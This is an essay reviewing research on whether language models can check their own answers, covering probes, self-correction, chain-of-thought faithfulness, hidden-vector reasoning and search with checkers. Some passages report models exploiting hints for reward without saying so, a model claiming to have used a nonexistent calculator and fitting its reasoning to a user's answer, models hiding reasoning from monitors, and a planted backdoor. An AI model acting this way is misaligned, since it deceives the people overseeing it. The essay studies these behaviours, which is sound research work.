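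To measure the gap for facts, Davidson and colleagues ask a model a question and then, in separate queries, ask it to judge a correct answer and a false one. If a proportion $\alpha$ of the answers it has to judge are false, its score as a judge is

$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{false})$$

When a model judges its own answers, $\alpha$ is the model's error rate. A judge that accepts every answer then has the same accuracy as the model's answers, so judging helps only if the judge's accuracy is higher than that.

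When asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. It accepted the correct score in 80% of cases and rejected a false one in 88%, for a judging score of 84% at $\alpha = 0.5$. If two people disagree about a game's score and one of them is right, the model accepts only the correct score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the false one 2.4% of the time.

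But the experimenters supplied those false scores, and a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to reject. For example, someone who remembers only that a friend was born in May can reject about 11 out of 12 false birthdays, but will name the right day only once in 31 guesses. Although this person is much better at checking than at answering, the check catches none of their own mistakes, because all of their guesses are in May.

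Some researchers define the generation-verification gap differently. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) takes several answers to each question and defines the gap as how often at least one is correct minus how often a verifier picks a correct one, so a large gap means that the judging is poor. Judging answers isn't always easier than producing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which language models were better at writing tests for programs than at telling which existing tests were correct.

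### How the gap changes during training

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts (for example, that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) because nobody outside the companies knows how often a commercial model has seen a given fact. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each invented fact but never on questions about it.

All the models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure with accuracy well above chance, but almost never named it when asked for the cure. More training usually closed the gap, though one of the smaller models never closed it.

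Partial memory may explain this order. Specifying a day of the year takes $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits, but specifying the month takes only about 3.6 bits and is enough to reject most false dates. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) shows that a model with too little memory for each fact must get some facts wrong, including ones it saw in training.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models further on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

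In another experiment, they rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new and old ones. Nothing in their training had indicated that the old answer was now false. In this case the models answered better than they judged, so a separate judge with the same training would accept outdated answers.

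GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts. They could neither produce nor judge most old lottery numbers, could judge many basketball scores that they couldn't produce, and did well at both on recent share prices. This fits the idea that a model needs less exposure to a fact to judge it than to produce it, although Davidson and colleagues could only estimate exposure from how widely people write about each topic.

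### Can probes tell right answers from wrong ones?

A model might represent that an answer is wrong and still give it. In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes could predict a model's errors from its activations, as well as the kinds of error it tended to make. The usual measure of such a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random correct answer as more likely to be right than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

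Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this signal in six open models that reason in writing. These models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try again. Probes could usually distinguish correct intermediate answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in most cases and above 0.9 in the best. The models often kept reasoning after reaching an answer that the probe could identify as correct, and stopping them once the probe's confidence was high enough reduced token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy.

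That is evidence of wasted effort more than of avoidable errors. The probe was also trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and the model has no such labels when it answers. For one model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so it had not found a general signal of correctness. *ChainSearch* (2026) adds that some of the problems were public before the models were trained, so the probes may partly have detected memorised answers.

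In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, detects its errors and conceals them. Their probe predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.95. But when asked to rate its confidence, the model gave its wrong answers an average of 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 it gave its correct ones.

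Yuan and colleagues' own results suggest that the probe mostly recognises hard questions. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. When they did this with four ordinary models, the probe rated the wrong answers as more likely to be wrong than the right ones, but by only 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probe would identify the wrong answer in 54% to 69% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer. In a fifth model, which was trained to reason in writing, the difference went the other way, but only 14 questions had both right and wrong answers, too few to draw a conclusion. Such a weak signal would explain why the probe was little use for choosing between 12 answers to one question. It picked a correct answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for taking the most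 common answer.

Other studies also suggest that difficulty accounts for much of the signal. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success from activations before the model has written anything, when there is no answer to evaluate. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations early in the reasoning add little to predictions across questions once each question's difficulty is known. They still help to distinguish between two answers to the same question, so some of the signal concerns the answer itself.

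Much of what a probe detects may also be visible in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used only simple features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked. On hard mathematics problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, while the text classifier had 0.78 and 0.77, respectively.

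The clearest cases of unused information are those where a probe can read the correct answer itself. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about 50 possible answers. In one version, when the model wrote a wrong answer, a probe on the last layer found the correct one 74% of the time.

This kind of signal also appears in some diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found it in all six diffusion models for code that it tested. Steering these models with the signal did not reliably improve their answers.

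### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that asking a model to review its own reasoning, without any hint about whether its answer was right, rarely helped and often made its answers worse.

Yuan and colleagues got a similar result with two small models from 2024. When they asked the models to revise every answer, accuracy fell from 60% to 57% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 70% to 67% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Even when they asked for revisions only of answers they knew were wrong, each model's accuracy rose by just one percentage point. Yet when the models answered each question 12 times from scratch, at least one answer was correct for about 90% of the questions.

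Newer models do much of their correcting before they give a final answer. Zhang and colleagues studied reasoning models that double-check their work and change course without being asked. Reinforcement learning encourages this, because a model that fixes a mistake before its final answer still gets the reward.

Written reasoning helps even with facts that need no working out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. When models designed to reason in writing did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

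Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that making GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 reason for longer hardly changed how well they produced or judged facts. It made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both correct and false statements. The results are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning. Basketball scores and share prices also have few associations that could help a model recall them.

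### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can also avoid an error by recognising in advance that it doesn't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about people. Features that lead it to decline are active by default, and other features suppress the refusal when they respond to a familiar name.

The model therefore says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the features for a known name, the model said that Batkin plays chess. The known-name signal evidently affects what the model does, unlike the error signal that Yuan and colleagues tried to use.

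But a model can recognise a name without being able to answer the question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model could not correctly name any of his papers. If so, the model had a check for whether the name was familiar but no working check for whether it could name a paper correctly. A better check would have let it decline to answer, but could not have supplied the title of a paper he did write.

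### Errors that a separate judge would share

If a model has no information about a fact, a judge with the same knowledge can't help it find the right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a general relationship between producing wrong answers and failing to recognise valid ones.

They imagine a test in which half the items are correct answers from an error-free source of training text and half are random wrong answers. The model's own probabilities act as the judge. If every question has at least $|E|$ possible wrong answers and at most $|V|$ valid ones, the judge accepts an answer when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

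$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is how often the model produces a wrong answer and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is how often the judge is wrong on the test. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the training source produce answers that the judge would accept.

Suppose a model knows 80% of the birthdays that people ask about. For the other 20% it has no information and picks each of the 365 days with equal probability. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The judge makes no mistakes about the known birthdays. For an unknown birthday, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on half of the items about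 unknown birthdays, or 10% of the whole test. The model and the source both produce answers that the judge accepts 80% of the time, so $\delta$ is 0 and

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times 0.10 - \frac{2}{364} - 0 \approx 19.5\%$$

The model's actual error rate is $0.2 \times 364/365$, or about 19.9%.

If the model instead said "I don't know" about every unknown birthday, it would make no errors. The theorem allows this because the judge would accept all of the model's answers but still only 80% of the source's, which raises $\delta$ to 0.2 and makes the bound negative. So a model doesn't have to invent facts, but the first stage of training rewards it for matching its source, which tends to keep $\delta$ small.

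Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model produces its text, so it also applies to systems that don't write one token at a time. A separate judge would not help with the unknown birthdays unless it had another source of information.

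Under the theorem, errors can also have causes other than missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The theorem also doesn't limit what a model could detect in a fresh query, because the judge in the theorem only compares the model's original probabilities with a threshold.

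### How many errors are within the model's reach?

Calderon and colleagues provide the best available estimate for facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it. These asked about the fact in both directions, such as where Oasis first played and which band first played at that club, with two wordings for each.

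GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about 26% to 34% of them without written reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. For GPT-5.2, more than 70% of the facts that counted as unknown even with reasoning were stored. This weakens the idea that most factual errors come from missing knowledge, at least for facts on Wikipedia, which models have probably learned unusually well. The test also favours this result, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once and as unknown if it fails once.

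A judge should easily recognise some of these facts. Most models did worse on questions that ask for a fact in reverse when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. *On the Tip of the Tongue*, another study of recall, reports that supplying only the first token of the correct answer fixed a large share of errors across 16 models. Many factual errors may therefore come from committing to a wrong first token, although supplying the correct one also gives away part of the answer.

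Subhnil and colleagues took each wrong answer the two Qwen3 models gave in mathematics and restarted the reasoning from many points within it, usually 8 or 16 times from each point. If almost none of these attempts succeeded, even from the beginning, they classed the problem as beyond the model. In other cases, the model could have succeeded at first but reached a point from which it almost never recovered. In a few cases, it could still recover at the last point tested.

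| Wrong answers | Out of reach | Within reach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, facts from Wikipedia | Under 30% not stored | Over 70% stored but not recalled |
| Qwen3-4B, hard mathematics | 56% beyond the model | 39% lost partway, 5% still recoverable |
| Qwen3-8B, hard mathematics | 53% beyond the model | 38% lost partway, 9% still recoverable |

The shares of problems counted as too hard for the two Qwen3 models may be too high. The original attempts could run to about 16,000 tokens, but the new attempts had to finish within 4,096, so some problems may have needed more tokens.

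A model would also not necessarily catch an error that is still recoverable. For Qwen3-8B, Subhnil and colleagues' probe rated 81% of the answers lost partway and 47% of those still recoverable as more likely right than wrong. Only about 17% of the model's answers were wrong, so even a well-calibrated probe would seldom give an answer less than a 50% chance of being right. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. Neither study asked the models to judge their own wrong answers in a fresh query, which would show more directly how many they could catch.

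## Does written reasoning make answers more reliable and easier to inspect?

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, can evaluate and reject their own candidate answers as they write, without a new prompt. People can also read the chain of thought, so it could in principle make answers easier to inspect as well as reduce errors.

### A search written out as text

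In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to solve puzzles by writing out a search. One puzzle is to cross a 10-by-10 grid that contains walls. The table below puts the first part of one training example into plain words. A conventional search program produced the example, and the model learned to write similar ones. Each square is labelled (row, column), counting from 0. The start is (7, 6) and the goal is (5, 2).

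| Written step | What it does |
|---|---|
| Start at (7, 6) | Records the current square |
| Up to (6, 6) | Proposes a move towards the goal |
| Up to (5, 6) | Proposes another, which reaches the goal's row |
| Left to (5, 5): wall | Checks the next move and rejects it |
| Left to (6, 5) | Backtracks to (6, 6) and tries a different move |
| Up to (5, 5): wall | Checks another way into the same square and rejects it |
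| Left to (6, 4) | Continues from (6, 5) |
| Up to (5, 4) | Gets past the wall, two moves from the goal |

When the search reaches the goal, the model copies the moves that led there into its plan and leaves out the dead end at (5, 6).

The model produces every line by predicting the next token, without a separate program to propose moves or look for walls. Roger's objection about needing a separate circuit for each candidate doesn't apply, because the same weights can evaluate (5, 6) at one position in the text and (6, 5) at a later one. Larger reasoning models search more loosely, in ordinary language, and mark a change of direction with phrases such as "let me try a different approach".

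### How reinforcement learning strengthens the search

After the model had learned to imitate the search program, Kang and colleagues gave it 20,000 new puzzles of each kind and let it try each one eight times. A program checked every attempt. A wrong plan or an invalid search step earned nothing, while a correct attempt with $N$ search steps earned

$$R = 1 - 0.005 \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} 0.99^t$$

The length penalty is always below 0.5, so a long correct attempt always scores higher than a wrong one. Training then made an attempt's tokens more probable if the attempt scored above the average of the eight, and less probable if it scored below.

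If attempts that back out of dead ends succeed more often, training makes backing out more common, without anyone having to label a particular check or change of direction as good. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, this second stage raised the success rate from 74.8% to 85.9%, while the average search became slightly shorter. On the grid puzzle, success rose from 90.6% to 94.9%.

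Developers train large reasoning models in a similar way on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. A program checks the model's answers, but only during training. When the model later answers a question, one network still proposes the steps, checks them and writes the answer.

### Is the same model more reliable with reasoning?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

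Their main measure is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each. If it gave $c_j$ correct answers out of six to variant $j$, its score on the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A single wrong answer among the 24 cuts the score to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers to that question avoid the wrong one.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

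Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with different amounts of reasoning. The table gives scores on the strict measure.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | All questions | Maths and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3,473 | 44.7% | 69.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 56.7% | 47.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,838 | 76.6% | 87.0% | 66.7% |
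| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 | 74.3% | 57.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 204 | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |

With reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on mathematical and symbolic questions, so using one network for every job doesn't rule out high reliability. The table may understate the benefit, because a model with no reasoning tokens could work through part of the problem in its visible answer. But the gains level off, and Gemini 4 Neon did no better with 9,852 tokens of reasoning than with 787.

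Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures. Across the 18 models, going from low to maximum effort added an average of 29.7 percentage points on logical deduction but only 1.9 on counting objects. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, often because a model miscounted objects or misjudged a position or direction. Perhaps written steps can only use what the network has already extracted from the picture, so counting again in words won't help if the network has mistaken two overlapping keys for one.

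Some older models did far worse on harder visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 tasks, including counting the regions in a drawing. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved only 9 tasks even at its highest effort setting, while people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, far below GPT-6.2 Astra.

Two rarer kinds of error resemble the failures of the chess networks. In 8% of wrong answers, a model gave the standard answer to a familiar puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. The 18 models also made 132 slips in simple text procedures, counted by model and question, and 111 of these came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the chain of thought contained the correct result, but the model gave a different final answer.

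Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates they report aren't representative of everyday use. The questions weren't trivial for people either, since individual testers working without tools got 91% of the original questions right.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers can't see that whole process, so they usually introduce an influence on the answer and check whether the chain of thought refers to it.

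Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered a question normally. It then saw the question again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, and another model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The faithfulness rate is

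$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The method comes from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a related experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but they mentioned this in their reasoning in less than 2% of cases.

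Young tested 12 open models and found higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation, but the kind of hint mattered a lot.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this option was right | 53.9% |
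| The question's metadata listed this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, Chen and colleagues found 39%, and Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59% with another set of cues. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', and Young's judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Within Young's study, the rate also depended on the method of judging. Of the answers influenced by the expert's opinion, the main judge counted 53.9% as faithful, while a second method, which looked for key phrases before asking other models to judge, counted 97.3%.

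The test can also count accurate reasoning as unfaithful. A model that is unsure may switch to the hinted option for an unrelated reason, in which case leaving out the hint is accurate. These rates therefore don't measure the share of a model's reasoning that is true.

Comparisons within one study are more informative. Chua and Evans found that a non-reasoning DeepSeek model described the cue's influence only 7% of the time, so training models to reason seems to have made their explanations more faithful about such cues. A user who sees only the final answer would still miss most acknowledgements of a hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

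Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary test questions and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

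### Written arithmetic and internal arithmetic

Researchers can check whether a model's explanation is true by comparing it with the computation inside the model. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel processes that together produced the answer, 95. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used something like a memorised addition table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

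When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the network used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, and that training didn't require them to match its own circuits.

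The model wrote that explanation after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also looked at reasoning written before the answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed the model computing the square root of 64. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one and seems to have guessed.

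In a third version of the problem, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5, so it worked backward, dividing 4 by 5, and reported a cosine of 0.8. The true value is about 0.76, with the angle in radians. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

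So the same model can write a genuine calculation or one made to fit a conclusion, and the two can look alike. These selected cases from an older model don't show how often either happens, and the tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

### Is reasoning more informative when the model needs it?

Researchers at METR argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it isn't strictly faithful. One reason is that a model can follow an easy hint, such as a professor's preference for answer C, within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. If a task needs more sequential steps than a forward pass allows, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later, and a reader then has a chance to see them.

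*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7 or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. If the final answer was then wrong, the model had probably relied on the changed step.

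With Gemma-2-9B, this happened in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The first figure comes from changed numbers and the other two from changed text, but the type of change doesn't explain the trend. Changing numbers in harder arithmetic problems led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, while changing text in school mathematics did so 6.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar trend.

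A model that gives the same answer after one step is changed may still have used the other steps, so the low figure for school mathematics doesn't prove that the written reasoning there had no effect. Jia and Mu also measured whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the internal computation. A step that the model invented, such as a made-up cosine value, could still strongly affect the answer.

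Their results also show that depending on written steps makes a model easier to monitor but more likely to be misled by a bad step. Reinforcement learning may ease this conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned its reasoning from a model trained that way, followed the changed steps less often. Ideally, a model would correct the error in writing, where a reader can see it. Jia and Mu's main classification method suggested that this model did so more often, but the split between written corrections and silent recoveries depended strongly on how they instructed the judge.

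Even reasoning that a model needs may not be readable. Young cites work by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showing that language models can hide reasoning steps in text that appears to be about something else.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

In written reasoning, each pass of the model produces a token that the next pass reads. Because the reasoning is in ordinary language, people and weaker, more trusted models can read it too. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls this safety benefit accidental, since developers adopted written reasoning to improve results.

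Hidden-vector reasoning, also called latent reasoning or "neuralese", removes the words from the loop. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a common version. At certain positions, the model doesn't choose a token. It takes the list of numbers that its final layer produced at the previous position, $\mathbf{h}_{k-1}$, and uses it as the basis of the next input:

$$\mathbf{z}_k = \mathbf{h}_{k-1}$$

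After several such steps, the model goes back to writing text. Training doesn't directly specify what the vectors $\mathbf{z}_k$ should contain.

Reasoning in vectors is appealing because a vector can hold much more information than a word. Choosing one of Qwen3-32B's 151,936 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,120 16-bit numbers can hold 81,920 bits. A network probably can't use all of that space, but it might keep several candidates open where a written chain would have to name one.

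This could improve the search but hide it again. Some researchers have claimed that these vectors carry out a breadth-first search, which follows many paths at once. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that the patterns taken as signs of such reasoning also appeared in comparable models without the hidden loop, and even in untrained models. So people could easily think the vectors are carrying out a search when they aren't.

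Researchers can partly inspect vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe detected misaligned reasoning in a model with a planted backdoor, even though the model's output looked normal. The researchers in that experiment knew what they were looking for. A reader of written reasoning can notice something unexpected without first training a probe to detect it.

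In June 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* still called it an open question whether leading models would move to hidden reasoning, since they learn to reason in language from human text and would need a lot more training to stop doing so. In September, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

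Kelly and colleagues' token counts are compatible with the report but don't confirm it. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.5 averaged 2,299 reasoning tokens per question and GPT-6 Astra averaged 382, although GPT-6 Astra was much more reliable. GPT-6 Astra may have done more of its reasoning without writing it out, written more concisely, or had less need to reason about such simple questions.

### Marking the branches of a written search

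Kang and colleagues' *LinTree* instead makes the written search more explicit. In the grid example, the step "Left to (6, 5)" doesn't show which square it starts from. Both a reader and the model can work out that the search has gone back to (6, 6), but this becomes harder after dozens of steps. LinTree numbers every position, and each step includes the number of the position it continues from, so this step would read roughly "from position 1, left to position 3".

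Kang and colleagues trained one model on each format, using the same searches. They also trained the same kind of model just to score possible moves while an outside program ran the search. The table gives the share of puzzles solved after reinforcement learning.

| System | Blocks puzzle | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written search, branches unmarked | 97.3% | 94.9% | 85.9% |
| Written search, branches marked | 100% | 100% | 89.6% |
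| Marked, with illegal moves blocked | not tested | not tested | 98.9% |
| Outside search program, model scores moves | 99.8% | 100% | 99.1% |

Without marked branches, the models often reached the goal in their written search but then gave a wrong final plan. This accounted for 71% of their failures in Sokoban and 94% on the grid. Marking the branches reduced the share in Sokoban to 45% and eliminated failures on the grid.

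The Sokoban results are close to a direct test of whether combining the jobs does harm, because the systems share a base model and training puzzles. The outside program was clearly ahead at first, but it had exact rules for what each move does, while the language model had to work out every new position itself. Once Kang and colleagues stopped the model from making illegal moves, it solved almost as many puzzles as the outside program and took fewer search steps, averaging 55 compared with 64. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from mistakes about the rules. The systems didn't use equal amounts of computation, though, because the outside program used the model to score every available move.

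In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) train a model on complete search trees, including failed attempts, using special tokens to mark the branches. They report 100% accuracy on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, compared with 17% for a model that wrote its reasoning as a single sequence.

Marked branches also make a search easier to inspect, because a program can rebuild the tree and check each step against the rules. Kang and colleagues already used such a check to set the reward, so a correct plan received none if the search before it contained an invalid step. This kind of check works for puzzles with exact rules and clearly defined positions, but in a legal argument or a medical diagnosis it is much harder to say what counts as a position or a valid step.

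## How much do explicit search and exact checkers improve reliability?

When a problem has exact rules, the model only has to propose answers, and a program can test each one before anyone relies on it. An exact checker never accepts a wrong answer to the question as formally stated, so these problems are the most favourable case for separating evaluation from search and output.

### Generating answers and checking them

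In the simplest version, a model answers the same question several times from scratch and a checker tests every answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as

$$y^* = \underset{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; V(x, y_i)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the answers and $V$ is the checker's score. An exact checker scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, so the loop can stop at the first answer that passes.

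If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $N$ tries include a correct answer is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each try has a 20% chance of being correct, ten independent tries will include at least one correct answer $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$ of the time, and an exact checker will find it.

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, no checker | 20% | 80% | 0% |
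| Ten tries, one picked at random | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| One try, exact checker | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Ten tries, exact checker | 89% | 0% | 11% |

Raising the share of questions solved from 20% to 89% takes both ten tries and a checker. Ten tries without a checker use ten times the compute and gain nothing, because a random pick from them is no more likely to be right than a single try. A checker with only one try to check removes the wrong answers but doesn't solve any more questions. Picking the most common answer is an easy substitute for a checker, but it fails when a model keeps making the same mistake.

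An exact checker also helps less when the model repeats its mistakes. A 20% success rate might mean that the model always solves one question in five and never solves the others. Ten tries would then be no better than one. Real models fall somewhere between this case and fully independent tries. Kelly and colleagues recorded some errors that recurred on every try, but the two small models that Yuan and colleagues tested usually gave at least one correct answer in 12 tries, so an exact checker would have helped them a lot.

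Sampling whole answers takes a lot of compute when correct answers are rare. If each try has a 1% chance of being correct, it takes about 230 tries to have a 90% chance of at least one correct answer.

### Searching through partial answers

A tree search tries to avoid this cost by dropping bad answers before they are complete. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, divides the work into proposing steps, rating partial solutions, testing for a finished solution, and choosing what to extend next. In the Game of 24, with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search might go like this:

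1. The model proposes 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. An evaluator, often the same model in a separate query, rates each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It should rate the second as impossible, because no combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24.
3. The search program drops the second position and asks the model to continue from the first. The model proposes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
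4. The model proposes 4 × 6 = 24, and a few lines of code confirm that the whole expression is correct.

Only the last check is exact. If the evaluator wrongly rates a good position as impossible, a program that keeps just the best few positions at each level can't return to it. The search can also repeat itself. Taking 10 − 4 first and 13 − 9 second leaves the same two numbers, 4 and 6, as doing the subtractions in the opposite order, but a program that compares only the text treats the two results as different positions. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) identifies such duplicates and unstable ratings as the main reasons tree search with language models wastes effort.

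Current reasoning models backtrack from dead ends in their own text, as Kang and colleagues' small model did on the grid. Sharon describes an ordinary chain of thought as committed to a single path, which was a fair description of most models in 2023, when researchers introduced this kind of search.

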